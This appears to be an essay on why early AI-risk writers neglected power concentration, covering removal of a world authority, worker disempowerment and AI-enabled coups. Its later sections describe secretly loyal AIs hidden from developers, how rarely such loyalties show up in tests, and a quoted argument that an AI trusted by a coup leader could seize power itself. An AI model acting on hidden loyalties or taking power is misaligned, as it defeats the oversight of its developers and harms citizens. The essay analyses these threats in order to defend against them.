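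Hibbard made this danger his main concern and others recognised it, but the institute that worked on AI risk full time put it aside.

### An authority that nobody can remove

Bostrom explained in detail why a bad singleton would face no outside correction. His 2005 note has only one sentence on how people might run a good one, in which he suggested that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals and actions. The note doesn't discuss how long those representatives would serve, who would settle disputes or how voters could dismiss a government that controlled every weapon. He wrote that the drawbacks of a singleton would depend partly on its "government structure", but he didn't compare any structures. This omission is serious because rules on these matters would be one of the few defences against the permanent tyranny he feared.

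Yudkowsky's Last Judge could refuse to start a guardian machine, and Goertzel's Nanny would hand over power within 200 years, but neither plan gave the people living under the machine a reliable way to remove it. The decentralists did not want a world authority, but their "nanarchy" had the same fault, because machines that no human could overrule would have enforced the law.

Models for a world authority run by people already existed. In 1958 the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn published *World Peace Through World Law*, a detailed revision of the United Nations Charter that weighted countries' votes by population and capped the size of a world police force. The early thinkers could have started from such work but neglected it, which fits Bell and Taillandier's finding that most transhumanists expected more from changing human nature than from designing better institutions.

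Hughes is a partial exception, since he wanted international agencies to answer to elected governments. Even so, this is the clearest omission, because advocates of a single authority and advocates of private order both left it largely unexamined.

### When employers no longer need workers

Several early thinkers expected machines to take most jobs. Hanson advised people to own shares, Hughes wanted a guaranteed income, and Hibbard wrote in 2012 that AI should eliminate poverty instead of causing it "by depriving people of any way to earn a living".

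The early thinkers mostly discussed income, but workers also lose influence when nobody needs their work. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. A guaranteed income can replace a wage but not the power to strike, so the government paying it may find it easy to cut. The tax on uploads that Hanson accepted as a last resort would leave people who owned nothing just as dependent on the government.

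*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. Drexler came closest to this idea in 1986, when he warned that a state with machines for workers and soldiers could get rid of its people, but he was describing something a government might do deliberately. In 2003, Yudkowsky said he might write off AI that could not rapidly improve itself as "ordinary politics". The early thinkers had most of the parts of the later argument but did not put them together.

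### Counted but not consulted

The early thinkers considered the welfare of people outside the United States and Britain. Yudkowsky proposed giving everyone alive an equal share of the solar system, and the machine he proposed later would have taken everyone's wishes into account. Bostrom thought that countries that attacked another country to stop a deadly technology might owe compensation to the people living there.

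But these plans gave foreigners benefits without letting them decide whether the project should go ahead. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers advising him on how to build his machine, but he wrote their advice himself. Goertzel mentioned China and Russia as countries that would take advantage of American restraint. Nationality alone does not explain this, since Bostrom and Sandberg were both Swedish.

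Mark Gubrud, whose work on nanotechnology Bostrom cited in his discussion of arms races, took foreign governments' interests more seriously. He argued that relying on unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for another world war, and he wanted an integrated international security system instead. That is hard to reconcile with Drexler's hope that the democracies would reach the technology first and hold their lead. Hibbard and Hughes favoured treaties, which foreign governments could at least refuse to sign. The people who most neglected foreign governments' interests were therefore those who expected one project to determine everyone's future.

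The problem has since become more practical. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors. Most countries therefore depend on a few foreign companies, and on the governments that regulate them, for AI hardware.

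### Four explanations

Yudkowsky had his own reason for not worrying much about who built an AI. To people who sometimes asked what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote one, he answered in 2004 that the solar system would end up covered in tiny copies of the Qur'an, whereas a careless university project might cover it in tiny smiling faces. Everyone would die in both cases, and he thought well-meaning researchers with venture capital were far more likely to get there first. He considered politics a distraction. Members of his SL4 mailing list could point out problems for free, but to argue about what kind of world his machine would create, they had to pay the institute $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass lasting until the singularity.

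If this belief that unsafe AI serves nobody caused the neglect, people who thought AI very hard to control should have worried less about who owned it. Yudkowsky and Hibbard fit this prediction well. Hibbard expected machines to learn human values, so his main concern was whose values they would serve. Muehlhauser fits less well, because he thought AI extremely hard to control but still took the political problem seriously.

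The belief explains the neglect better than it justifies it. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the first superintelligence escapes control, and half of the remaining cases end in dictatorship, the chance of dictatorship is 5 per cent, which is high enough for some people to work on it. The builder's motives can also affect whether the AI escapes. A reader of the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily have other people control it, so the AI could very easily take power for itself. If that is right, Yudkowsky had reason to worry about ambitious owners even on his own assumptions.

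Belief in a fast takeoff might also have made institutions seem irrelevant. If this explains the neglect, thinkers who expected slow progress should have paid more attention to institutions. Hibbard did, but Hanson, who thought carefully about law, wrote much less in his main works on emulations about how people without property would keep any political influence. Fast takeoff can also be a reason to worry more about institutions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists the erosion of checks on power as one of three ways in which very rapid progress could increase risk. One reason is that a ruler who automates the main functions of the state needs fewer people to cooperate. A fast takeoff therefore makes politics irrelevant only if nobody can control the resulting AI.

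Distrust of government explains why some early thinkers proposed few remedies better than it explains why they missed dangers. Distrust of legislatures helps explain why Yudkowsky and the Extropians proposed so few public institutions, while Hibbard and Hughes proposed several. But distrust of government can also make a writer more alert to abuses of power. Drexler did not much trust governments, and he noticed that they might stop needing their citizens. Caplan, another sceptic, wrote one of the fullest early accounts of how a world government could become a lasting tyranny.

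Technical training is the weakest explanation for what the early thinkers overlooked. If it had been the main cause, the social scientists and philosophers should have filled the gaps, but those who did included Hibbard, a computer scientist, and Drexler, an engineer. Bostrom, a philosopher, gave his singleton no constitution, and Bell, who became a law professor, wrote about courts run by private firms.

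None of these reasons fully explains why the early thinkers failed to say how people could remove a world authority, because even a safe machine or a benevolent government might need replacing. Yudkowsky partly left the question to his machine, which could have designed a legislature or a constitution if humanity wanted one. This was consistent with his low opinion of human planners, but people would have had to trust the machine before they had any institution for controlling it.

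### How a small group could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report published by Forethought, helps show what the early texts lacked. It describes how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. It starts from the premise that someone staging a coup normally needs many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed within three days. Elite troops had refused to storm the Russian parliament, whereas robots that always obeyed their commander would have stormed it.

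The table compares the report's three main dangers and several of its safeguards with the closest ideas from the early period.

| In the 2025 report | Closest early idea | What the early idea lacked |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader replaces soldiers and officials | Drexler (1986): a state may no longer need its people | A leader using the machines against the rest of the state |
| Developers build AI that is secretly loyal to them | Goertzel (2011): developers might secretly make the Nanny obey them | Tests for hidden loyalties |
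| A few people have exclusive access to the strongest AI | Hibbard (2003) on wealthy owners; Bostrom (2005) on an elite with a decisive lead | The steps from having such access to controlling a state |
| Enforced rules stop AI from helping with a coup | Yudkowsky (2004): the machine should not serve one owner | Rules for AI that normally does serve an owner |
| Audits and government oversight of AI projects | Hibbard (2003): inspectors in design teams | A search for loyalties that developers had hidden |
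| Shared access to the strongest AI, and several suppliers for critical government systems | Drexler (1986): AI systems could control other AI systems | Independent suppliers for armies and governments |

Nearly every idea in the report had an early counterpart, but these came from people who disagreed about most other things, and nobody had combined them with a careful account of how coups succeed or fail. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Tom Davidson for AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), observed that people worried about an AI catastrophe had often been concerned with misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. But an AI that helps its owner stage a coup may be doing what its owner intended.

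The later paper *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances somebody's interests in a way hidden from other legitimate parties, including its developer. The less often this loyalty affects the AI's behaviour, the harder it is to detect. If it does so in only one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Banerjee nevertheless thinks defenders have structural advantages, and recommends preventing anyone from secretly changing a model, its training data or the systems that train it.

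*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research into how rulers divide their armed forces to make coups harder. Dividing control over AI similarly helps only if no single coalition can block every route to restoring lawful government. Suppose there are three ways to stop a rebellious minister: the court and a cloud company could together cut off the minister's computers, the legislature and the army could together arrest the minister, or the court and a chip maker could together disable the minister's chips. A minister who won over the court and the army would defeat all three. Bostrom's singleton would have needed this kind of analysis.

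Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the 2025 report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that existing checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that people with vast AI workforces might get around them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power does not by itself amount to a catastrophe. Anyone predicting a catastrophe still has to explain how the power would do harm and why people could not correct it. Spreading powerful AI more widely creates other problems, because it may be harder to monitor.

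Concentration of power is no longer an obscure subject. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks it among the world's most pressing problems, despite great uncertainty about its scope and possible solutions. But few people work on it full time. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* attributes most of the work to Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI (its author's own organisation).

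### How to test the explanations

A handful of famous texts cannot show how common these omissions were. A better study would take a random sample of books, papers, blog posts and mailing-list messages written between 1986 and 2014, and limit the number from each author so that Yudkowsky and Hanson did not dominate the sample. It should also include work from the same years by scholars of arms control and technology who had no connection with the Extropians or the Singularity Institute. If those scholars neglected the same subjects, the cause was probably not specific to this small circle.

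Two readers would independently code each text for its author's political recommendation, professional training, trust in legislatures, expected speed of takeoff and view of how hard AI would be to control. Two other readers, using anonymized copies, would score how fully the text discussed each possible blind spot. A score of 0 would mean no mention, 1 a mention, 2 an explanation of how the danger might arise, and 3 an explanation with a remedy. The researchers would publish these definitions before they began and report how often the readers disagreed.

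The explanations predict different patterns. If writers neglected owners because they thought unsafe AI would serve nobody, then among those who expected an equally fast takeoff, the ones who thought control was hardest should have said the least about owners. If they neglected owners because they expected a fast takeoff, then among those who agreed on how hard control was, the ones who expected the fastest takeoff should have said the least. Separating the two explanations would be hard because the same people often held both beliefs. Hibbard, for example, expected a slow transition, thought machines could learn human values and trusted elected governments, so his concern about owners fits all three explanations. The study would need many authors, especially ones with unusual combinations of views.

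Researchers could also test whether Yudkowsky's fee discouraged discussion of political outcomes. They could count the messages on the subject on SL4 before and after he announced the fee in 2004, and compare the change with the one on the Extropians' list, which had no such fee. A fall on SL4 alone would suggest that the fee discouraged some of the discussion. If the subject was already rare on both lists, the neglect must have started earlier.
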